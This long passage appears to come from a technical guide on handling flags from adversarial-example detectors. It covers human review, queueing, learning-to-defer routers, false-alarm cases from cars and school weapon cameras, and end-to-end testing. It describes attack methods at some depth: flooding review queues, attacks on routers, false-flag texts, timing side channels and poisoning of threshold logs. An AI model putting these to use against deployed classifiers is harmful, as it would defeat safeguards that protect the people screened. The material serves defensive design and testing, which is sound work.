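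Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Seeing an earlier verdict on the screen shifted their ratings, and it made no difference whether they believed the verdict came from a computer or a person. Poor pictures make this worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's verdict had more influence when the faces were masked.

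A simple precaution is to hide the classifier's label until the guard has answered. The screen could show staff photographs of the five most likely matches in random order, with "none of these" as a sixth option. The label would give the guard some help on ordinary pictures, where the classifier is usually right, but it is in doubt on a flagged picture.

### The workload

In the earlier example, with 100 attacks among a million images, the detector raised about 50,000 flags at the 5% setting. At 20 seconds per image, a person would take about 278 hours to review them.

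The 20 seconds are an assumption. Participants in Reznik and colleagues' study labeled 203 pictures in a session of about 20 minutes, or roughly six seconds each, but they only had to choose between two labels. The table uses both speeds.

| False alarm rate | Flags | Attacks among them | Hours at 20 seconds each | Hours at 6 seconds each | Review time per flagged attack, at 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
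| 5% | about 50,000 | 39 | 278 | 83 | 7.1 hours |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 22 | 56 | 17 | 2.5 hours |

If the million images arrive in one day, the 278 hours of review would take about 46 people working six hours each. If they arrive over a month, two or three people could do it.

At the $12 an hour that Reznik and colleagues paid, each flag costs about 7 cents to review, and all 50,000 cost about $3,300. That is $85 per flagged attack, but less than a dollar per wrong label in the earlier example, where the flags include 3,500 ordinary mistakes.

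### Missing what hardly ever appears

A reviewer who works through those 50,000 flags will see one attack in about every 1,300 images. People miss rare targets far more often than common ones, which psychologists who study baggage and cancer screening call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

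Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners. Real targets can be much rarer than 1%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 0.115%, which is close to the 0.08% of flags that are attacks in the example. If reviewers missed 30% of the 39 flagged attacks, the detector and the reviewers together would stop only 27 of the 100 attacks.

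The obvious remedies have been disappointing. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than a second reviewer.

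It isn't clear how far these results apply to flagged images. In most of the experiments, people looked for an object hidden among others, whereas a face at the gate fills the picture. The question also matters, because a guard who is asked "Is this an attack?" will answer "no" almost every time and may start to do so automatically. Choosing among six options has no such default, which is another reason to hide the label. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on attacked pictures.

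### When the queue is full or the answer can't wait

One reviewer who needs 20 seconds per flag can handle 180 an hour. The queue becomes a problem well before that limit, because flags arrive irregularly. If arrivals are random and review times vary in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, then

average wait = 20 seconds × (share of time busy / share of time idle)

At 150 flagged images an hour, the reviewer is busy 83% of the time and an image waits 100 seconds on average. At 171 an hour, the average wait is more than six minutes, and at 180 or more, the queue keeps growing.

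An attacker can fill the queue by sending pictures that force a rejection. One such picture per second would keep 20 reviewers busy, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to pictures that nobody has time to review. If the system uses the classifier's labels for them, the attacker can flood the queue and then send the picture they want misclassified. Sending the overflow to the fallback avoids this, but honest users then get the fallback too. Raising the detector's threshold when the queue is long has a similar weakness to using the labels, because it lets more attacks through at a time the attacker can choose. Limiting how many places in the queue one sender can take is safer, as long as the attacker can't easily pose as many senders.

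Some decisions can't wait for human review, even when there is no queue. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in one second and 278 metres in the 20 seconds of a review, and a driver who is asked to take over needs time as well. Reviewers pressed for an instant answer would make more mistakes and rely more on the machine. In these cases the system has to use its fallback first, and a person can check the image afterwards to find out whether it was an attack and whether the detector needs adjusting.

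### Learning who should decide

Sending every flagged image to a person is a crude rule because it doesn't account for how well the person classifies that kind of image. In learning to defer, a developer trains a component, often called a router, to choose which agent decides each case. The agents are usually the main model and one or more experts, which may be people or other models.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give the standard rule. For an input x, the router should choose the expert j with the lowest

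expected loss from j's answer to x + β_j

where β_j is the fee for consulting that expert. Suppose a wrong label costs 1000, as before, the guard's time costs 15, and the guard is wrong in 0.5% of cases. Consulting the guard then costs 15 + 5 = 20. The classifier charges no fee, so the router should consult the guard when the chance that the label is wrong exceeds 2%. This is Chow's rule with r = 20. But if the light is bad and the guard's error rate rises to 3%, consulting the guard costs 45, and the router should do so only when the label has more than a 4.5% chance of being wrong.

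The same paper extends the rule to choosing what information the expert receives, since a source that helps one expert may add little for another. At the gate, the router could decide whether to also show the guard the badge records. Its experiments did not involve images.

A person's error rate also changes during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give the router a recent history of the expert's right and wrong decisions so that it can adapt to fatigue and bias. They report better results than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. Such a history would be hard to compile at a gate, because nobody may ever discover that the guard let in the wrong person.

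### Attacks on the choice of expert

The router is another program that processes the image, so an attacker can target it too. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which the developer trains the agents first and the router afterwards. Some of their attacks send a case to any agent worse than the best one. Others send it to an agent the attacker has chosen, perhaps a weak one or an accomplice who is paid per case.

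Their defence, SARD, trains the router with the usual loss for choosing a costly agent, plus a penalty for how much a small change to the image can shift the router's preferences between agents. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, given suitable assumptions about the available routers, the router's choices approach the best possible under attack as a closely related training loss approaches its lowest possible value. The proof covers average performance and doesn't certify any single decision.

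SARD was tested on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, each right 94% of the time on its own categories. The third expert was weak because it had only a few categories. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Condition | Ordinary router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack towards any worse agent | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack towards the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
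| Attack towards the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Attack towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked images, which is a lot if attacks are rare. In a stream of a million images with 100 attacks, it would get about 58,000 more unattacked images wrong and between 8 and 51 more attacked images right, depending on the attack. If all mistakes were equally harmful, SARD would be better against attacks towards the weak expert only when they made up more than about 10% of the images.

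The trade-off was much better on Pascal VOC, a dataset for locating and naming objects in photographs. The experts were two networks, one trained on animals and one on vehicles. The attack towards any worse agent cut the ordinary system's score on a standard 100-point accuracy measure from 44.4 to 9.7, and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0.

No people took part in either experiment. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the attack disturbs only the router and leaves each agent's own answer unchanged. This is reasonable for a guard looking at a small perturbation, but an attacker could try to fool both the classifier and the router with the same picture. The CIFAR-100 test applied no penalty for consulting an expert, so its accuracy figures don't show the burden of many needless referrals.

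### Flags that waste the reviewer's time

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) studies, using text rather than images, an attacker who wants the reviewer to stop believing the detector. In this setting, a website's classifier screens posts, a detector looks for signs of tampering, and a moderator reads what the detector flags. The attacker alters a post so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly. The moderator sees a correct label and a warning that seems wrong.

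Rusert tested three detectors on four datasets, one of news articles and three of film reviews. Before the attack, the detectors correctly passed most of the texts. The table shows how far that accuracy fell, averaged over the datasets and the three classifiers used with each.

| Detector | Average fall in detection accuracy | Average rise in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WDR | 38.7 points | 3.0 points |
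| FGWS | 62.3 points | 7.8 points |
| UAPAD | 39.0 points | 7.7 points |

Rusert counts these flags as detector errors, but someone did tamper with the texts. So a moderator who dismisses the flag as a malfunction misses an attack on the review process.

Three annotators also judged 40 texts of each kind and could see the classifier's label and the detector's verdict. Their majority vote agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of the false-flag texts. This supports the idea that such flags damage trust, though the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The study also didn't follow moderators over time to see whether they began to ignore flags.

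Retraining one of the detectors on false-flag texts raised its accuracy against a new round of the attack by only 5 to 9 points. A simple check that overrides a flag when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold did much better, on the reasoning that an ordinary attack usually leaves the classifier less sure of its label. For FGWS on the news articles, a threshold of about 0.9 raised accuracy on false-flag texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but detection of ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

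That drawback could be much greater for images. An attacker who alters a picture can often make the classifier very confident in the wrong label, and the confidence check would then cancel the flag before the guard saw the picture. It would be safer to use confidence to decide which flagged pictures the guard sees first and keep the fallback in force for the rest.

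## What false alarms cost in deployed vision systems

No company appears to have published the false alarm rate of an adversarial example detector running in a product. Research papers sometimes leave out false alarms too. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey aimed at self-driving cars, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues point out that three of the papers they cover reported accuracy on untampered images without counting false alarms as errors.

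Evidence on the effects of false alarms therefore has to come from other systems, such as cars that brake for obstacles, gates that check for masks and cameras that detect guns. These cases can show what people do after an alarm, who bears the consequences and whether a second check helped, but not how often an adversarial example detector would flag ordinary images, which depends on its own score and threshold. The alarms also differ in meaning, since a weapon camera's alert is the classifier's label, "gun", whereas an adversarial example detector's flag is a reason to doubt the label.

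News reports are also a biased sample, because a false alarm that a guard dismisses in ten seconds doesn't make the news. They are better evidence of how badly a response can go than of how often responses go badly.

### Cars that brake or stop without cause

In February 2022, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about cars that braked suddenly at highway speed for no apparent reason. Such a false alarm puts the people in the car and the driver behind at risk.

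That is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it isn't a false alarm rate. Most drivers whose cars brake for no reason probably never report it to a regulator, and some of the complaints may concern braking that had a cause. Nobody outside the company could say how many correct decisions the cars made over the same distance.

Emergency braking leaves no time for a person to check the classification. For slower decisions, the driver is the obvious person to check it, but drivers' response times vary widely. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A car at 110 km/h travels between 58 and 785 metres in that time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows the driver ten seconds to respond before the car starts bringing itself to a stop. In ten seconds, a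 car at the same speed travels about 300 metres and is well past any doctored sign that triggered the alarm.

Some designers therefore give the car several fallbacks. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a design with four levels and report vehicle tests of the monitors that trigger them:

1. Several different AI models each produce a list of the objects around the car. If one model's list deviates too far from the others, a voting program leaves it out.
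2. If a monitor finds an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to a program that doesn't use AI. This program groups the laser scanner's measurements into clusters and classifies them by shape, for example treating a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.
3. If the problem is critical, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop.
4. If the car can't resolve the problem itself, a remote operator can change its driving mode, drive it from a distance or send someone to help.

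A false alarm at the first level does very little harm, because the car loses one model's output and drives on. This is a big advantage over a design that stops the car at every flag. But voting is meant to handle a single faulty model. If a sticker fools most of the models, the program will leave out the ones that are right. The second level is harder to fool with a sticker because the shape-based program ignores printed patterns, but this also means it can't read a speed limit.

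Slowing down can also cause problems that a check for collisions misses. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars whose route planner gave faulty commands. A monitor could reject a command and make the car slow down in its lane instead. A trip counted as a success only if the car passed its checkpoints, stayed out of closed areas and stayed within its fuel budget. The table gives averages over 108 trips per method.

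| Monitor | Fallbacks per trip | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Looks for collision risks (ORCA) | 49.6 | 40% |
| Checks whether the car is breaking a trip rule now | 30.3 | 44% |
| Predicts whether the trip can still succeed | 5.4 | 73% |

The margin of error is 8 or 9 percentage points, so the first three results are indistinguishable. Two of those monitors intervened dozens of times per trip with no measurable benefit to the trip as a whole. The faults were in the planner, not the images, so these figures don't show how well any of the monitors would handle an attack.

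Stopping can itself be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic, which is a sensible fallback in most situations but here dragged her about 20 feet.

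A car that stops for a second check can also block traffic. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo said that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights, but so many requests arrived together that some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion. Each request may have been reasonable, but the system for answering them was sized for ordinary days.

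An attacker could also force rejections deliberately. If the fallback is to stop, a single sticker by the road could halt every passing car that uses the same detector. Other drivers would be stuck behind them, even if their own cars didn't use it.

### Face checks at gates and on phones

Face recognition systems already use detectors that resemble those for adversarial examples. Someone can hold a printed photograph or a screen up to the camera, or wear a mask, and a separate program scores how likely this is. The international standard for testing these programs, ISO/IEC 30107-3, calls such an attempt a presentation attack and defines two main error rates:

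- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the program classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it classifies as attacks.

BPCER is effectively a false alarm rate. APCER is close to the share of attacks a detector misses, but it also counts attempts that would have failed anyway because the face on the mask doesn't match anyone enrolled. The standard therefore has a separate measure for impostors who get past both the attack detector and the face comparison.

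Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack. Suppose a program misses 1% of printed photographs and 40% of silicone masks. In a test with equal numbers of both, it misses about 20%, but a determined intruder will use a mask, which the program misses 40% of the time. The same reasoning applies to adversarial example detectors, such as the verifier described earlier that caught many L∞ attacks and almost no L2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

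If 1,000 employees arrive at a gate in the morning and the BPCER is 5%, the program flags 50 of them. The simplest second check is to let them look at the camera again. If errors on the two tries have the moderate correlation used earlier (0.3), about 17 people would be flagged twice and need a guard. But an intruder also gets a second try. If his mask passes 20% of the time and the tries are independent, a second try raises his chance of getting through to 36%.

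If the queue is short, it may be better to send people to the guard after one failure. A guard who inspects someone in person can see the edge of a mask or a photograph held in front of a face, without relying on the camera's picture. Each inspection takes the guard's time and delays everyone waiting behind that person.

On a phone, the fallback is a passcode, which takes a few seconds to enter. Apple's Face ID requires it after five failed attempts to match a face. Google's requirements for the strongest class of biometric unlocking on Android phones allow sensors to accept up to 7% of spoofs and to reject the genuine user up to 10% of the time. Phone owners can tolerate that rejection rate because the fallback is so quick, but a gate that turned away one employee in ten would soon have a long queue. The short delay on a phone corresponds to a small r in the cost rule given earlier.

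These figures are limits and test measures, not results from daily use. Few operators publish how often their gates flag genuine users in winter coats or low sun, and someone planning the guard's shifts would need that rate.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

False alarms from weapon-detecting cameras are better documented publicly, mainly because of one case. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a program that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, who was waiting outside with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Police pointed guns at the boys, handcuffed and searched all four, and found no weapon.

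Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, a joint statement with the police, gives most of the timeline. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it |
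| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Reviewers had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before any officer reached the school. In a statement printed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert says that school safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who had received it was notified. The students' complaint also says that officials had cancelled it, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). The schools, the police, Omnilert and the students have very different interests in the lawsuit, so their agreement that the alert was cancelled is strong evidence.

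Accounts differ on why the cancellation failed to stop the police. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, describes an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal told investigators about opening the alert from a text message, pausing the video to enlarge it, and noticing the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The investigators accepted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the later message. The students' lawyers say the principal overrode the cancellation, and no court has ruled on the disagreement.

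Information also went missing at each step. The first officer was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like a witness's account, not a program's guess about a picture. According to the complaint, the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. The inspector general warned in a report that the school system loses control over alerts once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

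### The check worked, but the alert went around it

Omnilert and the school system both said the software worked as intended, which is fair in a narrow sense. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a gun to trained people because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. A low threshold is reasonable if a second check is reliable and takes little effort.

The check seems to have taken little staff time. The students' lawyer claims that Omnilert raises 12 false alarms a day in the county. If three people each spend two minutes on every alarm, as at Kenwood, the reviews take 72 minutes of staff time a day across the school system.

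The system's weakness was that it also sent the unreviewed alert to people who weren't supposed to act on it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. The school system says it sends these notifications to other staff only "for awareness purposes". But once they have seen a picture labeled "gun", a cancellation works only if they all read it.

Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

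1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

With 12 false alarms a day, this would happen about three times a day. Most people who missed a cancellation would presumably do nothing, but one person calling the police would be enough to cause a problem. With five recipients, the chance that someone misses the cancellation falls to about 10%, and if only the reviewers receive the alert, no one else needs a cancellation. The 2% is invented, but the calculation supports the inspector general's recommendation that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. The investigators also recommended using Omnilert's app instead of text messages and holding training twice a year.

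In a real shooting, holding back the alert until someone has checked it would mean the principal heard about the gun a minute or two later. That delay might matter a great deal, but the district could release any alert that nobody has reviewed within, say, 30 seconds.

According to the complaint, Omnilert's monitoring team had also looked at the picture and approved the alert before the district's staff cancelled it. If so, two groups of people checked the same picture and reached opposite conclusions. The software's confidence was 90%, according to the complaint, so a rule that skips review for high-confidence alerts could easily have made things worse.

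### What the alert figures do and don't measure

Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That slightly overstates the finding, because an alert about a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol might have some basis without requiring a call to the police. Most of the alerts were probably still mistakes.

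Either way, the figure is a share of alerts, not a false alarm rate. The school system put the number of cameras at over 7,000, and the inspector general put it at 9,500. At twelve false alarms a day, the average camera would raise one about every two years. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate, but the district's reviewers receive the alerts from all the cameras and would still find that almost none of them matter. The base-rate problem therefore arises here too, even though this system raises far fewer false alarms per image than any adversarial example detector discussed so far.

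Baltimore City, a separate school district, has published better figures, though for walk-through sensors rather than cameras. Its 27 high schools use Evolv entry scanners. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 14,000 students pass through them each morning and about 30% of entries trigger an alert, nearly always because of items such as laptops and drink cans. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 156 per school, and roughly 756,000 over a 180-day school year. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a BB gun in the next.

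If a bag search takes 15 seconds, these alerts take up about 39 minutes of one guard's time at each school every morning. The students queue and open their bags, but no one points a gun at them. So a system with a very high false alarm rate can do less harm than one with a very low rate if its fallback is milder. The figures don't show whether the scanners work. A school official suggested that they deter students from bringing weapons, but the figures would be the same if few students ever brought them, or if the scanners missed the ones they brought.

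### When the reviewers agree with the machine

On 9 December 2025, a program called ZeroEyes flagged a student with a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. Human reviewers, who served as the second check, wrongly confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into lockdown. Police officers then looked at the security cameras and saw that the supposed weapon was the clarinet.

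The student's pose and clothing made the mistake easier to make than the headlines suggest. According to a police report cited in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), he was holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. He was also wearing camouflage as a costume for the school's Christmas dress-up day.

In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that a computer has told the reviewer that there is a gun and that seconds may be critical. This is close to the experiments described earlier, in which people leaned towards a verdict on the screen. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) says that capturing an image, validating it and sending officers supposedly takes less than five seconds in total. The Kenwood reviewers took up to two minutes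 and got it right. Two cases are too few to establish the effect of time, but a reviewer with two or three seconds can hardly do more than agree or disagree with a first impression.

Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that, after the lockdown, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The request put some of the blame for the false alarm on a boy who told police that he hadn't realised how he was holding his clarinet.

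ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That figure doesn't show what share of its alerts were correct, because it leaves out the harmless objects that its reviewers mistakenly confirmed as guns. Jacobs found that the company had released little public data on false alarms.

Setting a low threshold and accepting more false alarms doesn't guarantee detection either. In January 2025, a student at a Nashville high school that used Omnilert shot and killed another student in the cafeteria. The software raised no alert, and the company told Undark that the gun was never visible to the cameras running it.

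### Whether false alarms fall evenly

All four students at Kenwood are Black, and Allen's family believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in Omnilert. According to the Banner, this is because the software doesn't use a person's race or gender and analyzes only a moving object.

A program that has no information about race can still flag one group more often, for instance if its score depends on the contrast between a hand and a dark object. Checking for this would require comparing how often people in each group trigger a false alarm with how much time they spend in front of the cameras. An auditor could use the district's thousands of past alerts to do this. The inspector general's finding is some evidence against deliberate targeting, but without such a comparison it provides little evidence about whether error rates differ between groups.

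The US standards institute, NIST, compared many face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches, which let the wrong person in, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False rejections varied less, often by a factor below 3. But a factor of 3 is noticeable to someone who uses the same gate once every working day. If the gate wrongly rejects one employee 1% of the time and another 3%, the first can expect about two false rejections over 220 working days and the second about seven.

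Unequal treatment can also begin after the alarm. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and the students' lawyer said that the same failures would probably not have happened. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, saying that would have been "a real problem". Even if a detector raises false alarms equally often for everyone, when the response is an armed search, they do more harm to people who have more reason to fear one. A district would miss this difference if it measured only Omnilert's error rates or assigned a single value to the harm of a false alarm.

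### Alarms that people stop believing

Fewer than 1% of alerts in Baltimore County require the police, so a reviewer could cancel every alert without looking and be right more than 99% of the time. Nothing in the public record suggests that the reviewers do this, and at Kenwood they evidently looked. But if a reviewer stopped looking, nobody would notice until a real gun appeared. A district could check whether reviewers are looking by occasionally inserting test pictures with guns in them.

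Some of the police officers at Kenwood already seem to have had a low opinion of the system. Simpson reports that after the search one of them commented, "It's the Omnilert", and according to the complaint, another told the students that "AI is not the best". They had still drawn their guns. Officers who doubt alerts in general may feel unable to ignore a particular one.

False alarms can also lead operators to abandon a detector. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported in November 2026 that Hempfield Area High School had switched off Wi-AI, a system that kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Wi-AI is not camera-based. The school was one of several that had agreed to help train it, so a high error rate was to be expected.

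The school district in Utica, New York, dropped its Evolv scanners and went back to ordinary metal detectors for the opposite reason, after a student carried a hunting knife through a scanner in 2022 and attacked a classmate with it. In Baltimore County, the students want a court to suspend Omnilert and similar systems until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The county could adopt all of these procedures without a more accurate classifier.

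## Setting up and testing the whole response

At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the alert and the police still came, partly because people outside the review had already seen it. An operator can prevent some failures of this kind by planning every stage of the response before switching on the detector. For the office gate, the plan could go in this order:

1. Estimate the harm from a wrong label and the harm from no label (L and r in the earlier cost rule).
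2. Choose the fallback. The gate could stay shut and ask for a badge and a PIN, so that a stolen badge alone isn't enough.
3. Set two thresholds on the detector's score. The system uses the label if the score is below the lower threshold, runs a second check if it is between the two, and rejects the image immediately if it is above the higher one.
4. Set a time limit for the check and reject the image when the limit expires. If the system used the label instead, an attacker could get a wrong one accepted by making the check slow.
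5. Cap the number of flagged images that a person reviews per hour, both in total and for any one sender. The rest go to the fallback.
6. Decide what to tell the person at the gate.
7. Log what happens to each flagged image and use the log to reset the thresholds at fixed intervals.

The operator may have to repeat the first two steps, because a slow fallback makes a missing label more harmful. The time limit depends on how long the decision can wait. A two-second delay at a gate causes little trouble. If a sign comes into view 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car needs 30 metres to slow down, the classifier, detector and check have about two seconds in total.

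### Comparing four policies

The earlier example had 1,000,000 images, including 100 successful attacks, and a detector that flagged about 39 of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose the second check clears (uses the label of) 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the flagged attacks. These two percentages are invented. An attacker who has adapted to the check might get 90% of the flagged attacks past it instead of 10%.

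The last policy in the table uses both thresholds. It rejects every image above the detector's 1% setting and checks those between the 1% and 5% settings.

| Policy | Untampered images turned away | Attacks let through | Attacks let through if the attacker adapts to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every label | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reject every flag | about 50,000 | 61 | 61 |
| Check every flag | about 5,000 | 65 | 96 |
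| Check some flags, reject the highest scores | about 14,000 | 63 | 77 |

Compared with rejecting every flagged image, checking every one avoids wrongly rejecting about 45,000 untampered images but lets through about four more attacks. Checking is therefore the better choice unless one attack does more harm than about 11,600 wrongful rejections. If we also count the burden of each check as a tenth of the harm of a rejection, as in the earlier example, that threshold falls to about 10,300.

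Against the adapted attacker, checking every flag lets through 35 more attacks than rejecting them all, and the break-even falls to about 1,300 rejections per attack. This matches the detector's ratio of about 1,300 false alarms to each attack it catches, because the adapted attacks now pass the check exactly as often as untampered images do. The check can no longer tell them apart, so the operator could get the same result by clearing nine flags in ten at random. Using every label is better than checking if an attack that gets through does less harm than 1,300 rejections, and rejecting every flag is better if it does more.

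The next table shows the total harm from both kinds of mistake, measured in thousands of wrongful rejections. It excludes the cost of running the check.

| Policy | Attack costs 1,000 rejections | Same, adapted attacker | Attack costs 10,000 rejections | Same, adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every label | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reject every flag | 111 | 111 | 662 | 662 |
| Check every flag | 70 | 101 | 656 | 966 |
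| Check some, reject the highest | 77 | 91 | 643 | 782 |

An operator who doesn't know whether attackers have adapted can compare the harm each policy could allow in either case. Suppose an attack does as much harm as 10,000 rejections. Compared with the best alternative, rejecting every flagged input adds harm equal to at most 19,000 rejections if attackers haven't adapted, and prevents harm equal to at least 120,000 if they have, so it is the safer choice. If an attack does as much harm as 1,000 rejections, the policy with two thresholds is a reasonable compromise, since it is close to the least harmful in one case and the least harmful in the other.

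These totals count only attacks and leave out ordinary mistakes among the flagged images, which make rejecting or checking more worthwhile than the table suggests. A different attack could make it less worthwhile. Against the L2 attack that the detector mostly missed, rejecting every flagged image would turn away about 18,000 untampered images for each attack stopped.

The check also reduces people's work from about 278 hours to about 28 if they review only the images it doesn't clear.

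### What the sender learns

The message at the gate should help an honest employee without helping an intruder. "Please use your badge" does this well enough if the gate shows it after every refusal, whatever the reason. The message should never include the score. A website that holds back pictures also needs to let honest users appeal, and a person should decide each appeal.

Even if the messages are identical, an attacker can learn from how long each answer takes. Suppose the gate opens in 0.1 seconds for an unflagged image and in 0.8 seconds for one that the detector flags and the check then clears. An intruder who times the gate can tell which happened to his picture. Delaying every answer to 0.8 seconds would hide this, but every employee would wait that long. Delaying only the refusals avoids the extra wait and hides which stage refused an image, but an attacker can still tell when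 the check has cleared one.

### What the log can and can't correct

For each flagged image, the log should contain the score, the result of the check, the time taken, the final decision and, if it becomes known, the true label. The operator can then measure how many false alarms the check clears and how long people wait. If the false alarm rate drifts from 5% to 8% in winter, the operator will see a rise in flags in the log, but may have to investigate to rule out an attack.

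Resetting the threshold automatically is risky because an attacker can add images to the log used to set it. Suppose the system sets the threshold each month so that 5% of recent images exceed it, on the assumption that nearly all of them are untampered. An attacker then sends suspicious images that make up 2% of the total. These images take up part of the 5%, so the new threshold flags only about 3.1% of the honest images and catches fewer real attacks. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold only from images whose origin someone has confirmed, and by having a person approve large changes.

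The operator can learn very little about missed attacks from the log, because only about one unflagged image in 15,500 is an attack and a reviewer might not recognise it. To estimate how many attacks get through, the operator has to run its own attacks on the system.

### Attacking the chain as one system

In this example, a tester who measures the check separately might find that it lets through 10% of attacks, and conclude that only four of the 39 flagged attacks will succeed. That conclusion holds only if the attacks in the test were designed to beat the check as well as the classifier and the detector. Otherwise, 35 of the 39 could succeed.

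Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend attacking each detector directly, including with attacks that the developer didn't use in training, checking that every altered image stays within the budget, and reporting how often the attacks succeed. The success rate matters because their detection rates cover only attacks that had already fooled the classifier. If an attack fools the classifier on just 5% of images, the whole system is safer than the detection rate alone would suggest. But a low success rate can also mean that the tester's attack was weak.

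With two thresholds, an attacker can get a wrong label accepted in two ways. He can keep the score below the lower threshold, so that the check never runs. Or he can accept a flag, keep the score below the higher threshold and fool the check. A tester should search for both kinds of image:

- For an unflagged image, the search lowers the classifier's loss for the wrong label and the detector's score together.
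- For a cleared image, the search lowers the losses for the wrong label in both the classifier and the check, and adds a penalty only when the score rises above the higher threshold.

The tester should count an original image as vulnerable if either search succeeds. Averaging the two success rates would understate the vulnerability, because an attacker can use whichever search works.

Parts of the response can block an attack's search for harmful images without making the system safer. Many attacks follow gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel affects the output. A yes-or-no threshold or a vote among masked copies has no useful gradient, so the search can stall even though harmful images exist. Vashagh and Razavi-Far warn that this can make a system look more robust than it is. The tester can replace such steps with smooth approximations during the search, then run the finished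 images through the real system. Attacks that use only the system's answers are also worth running, since they need no gradients.

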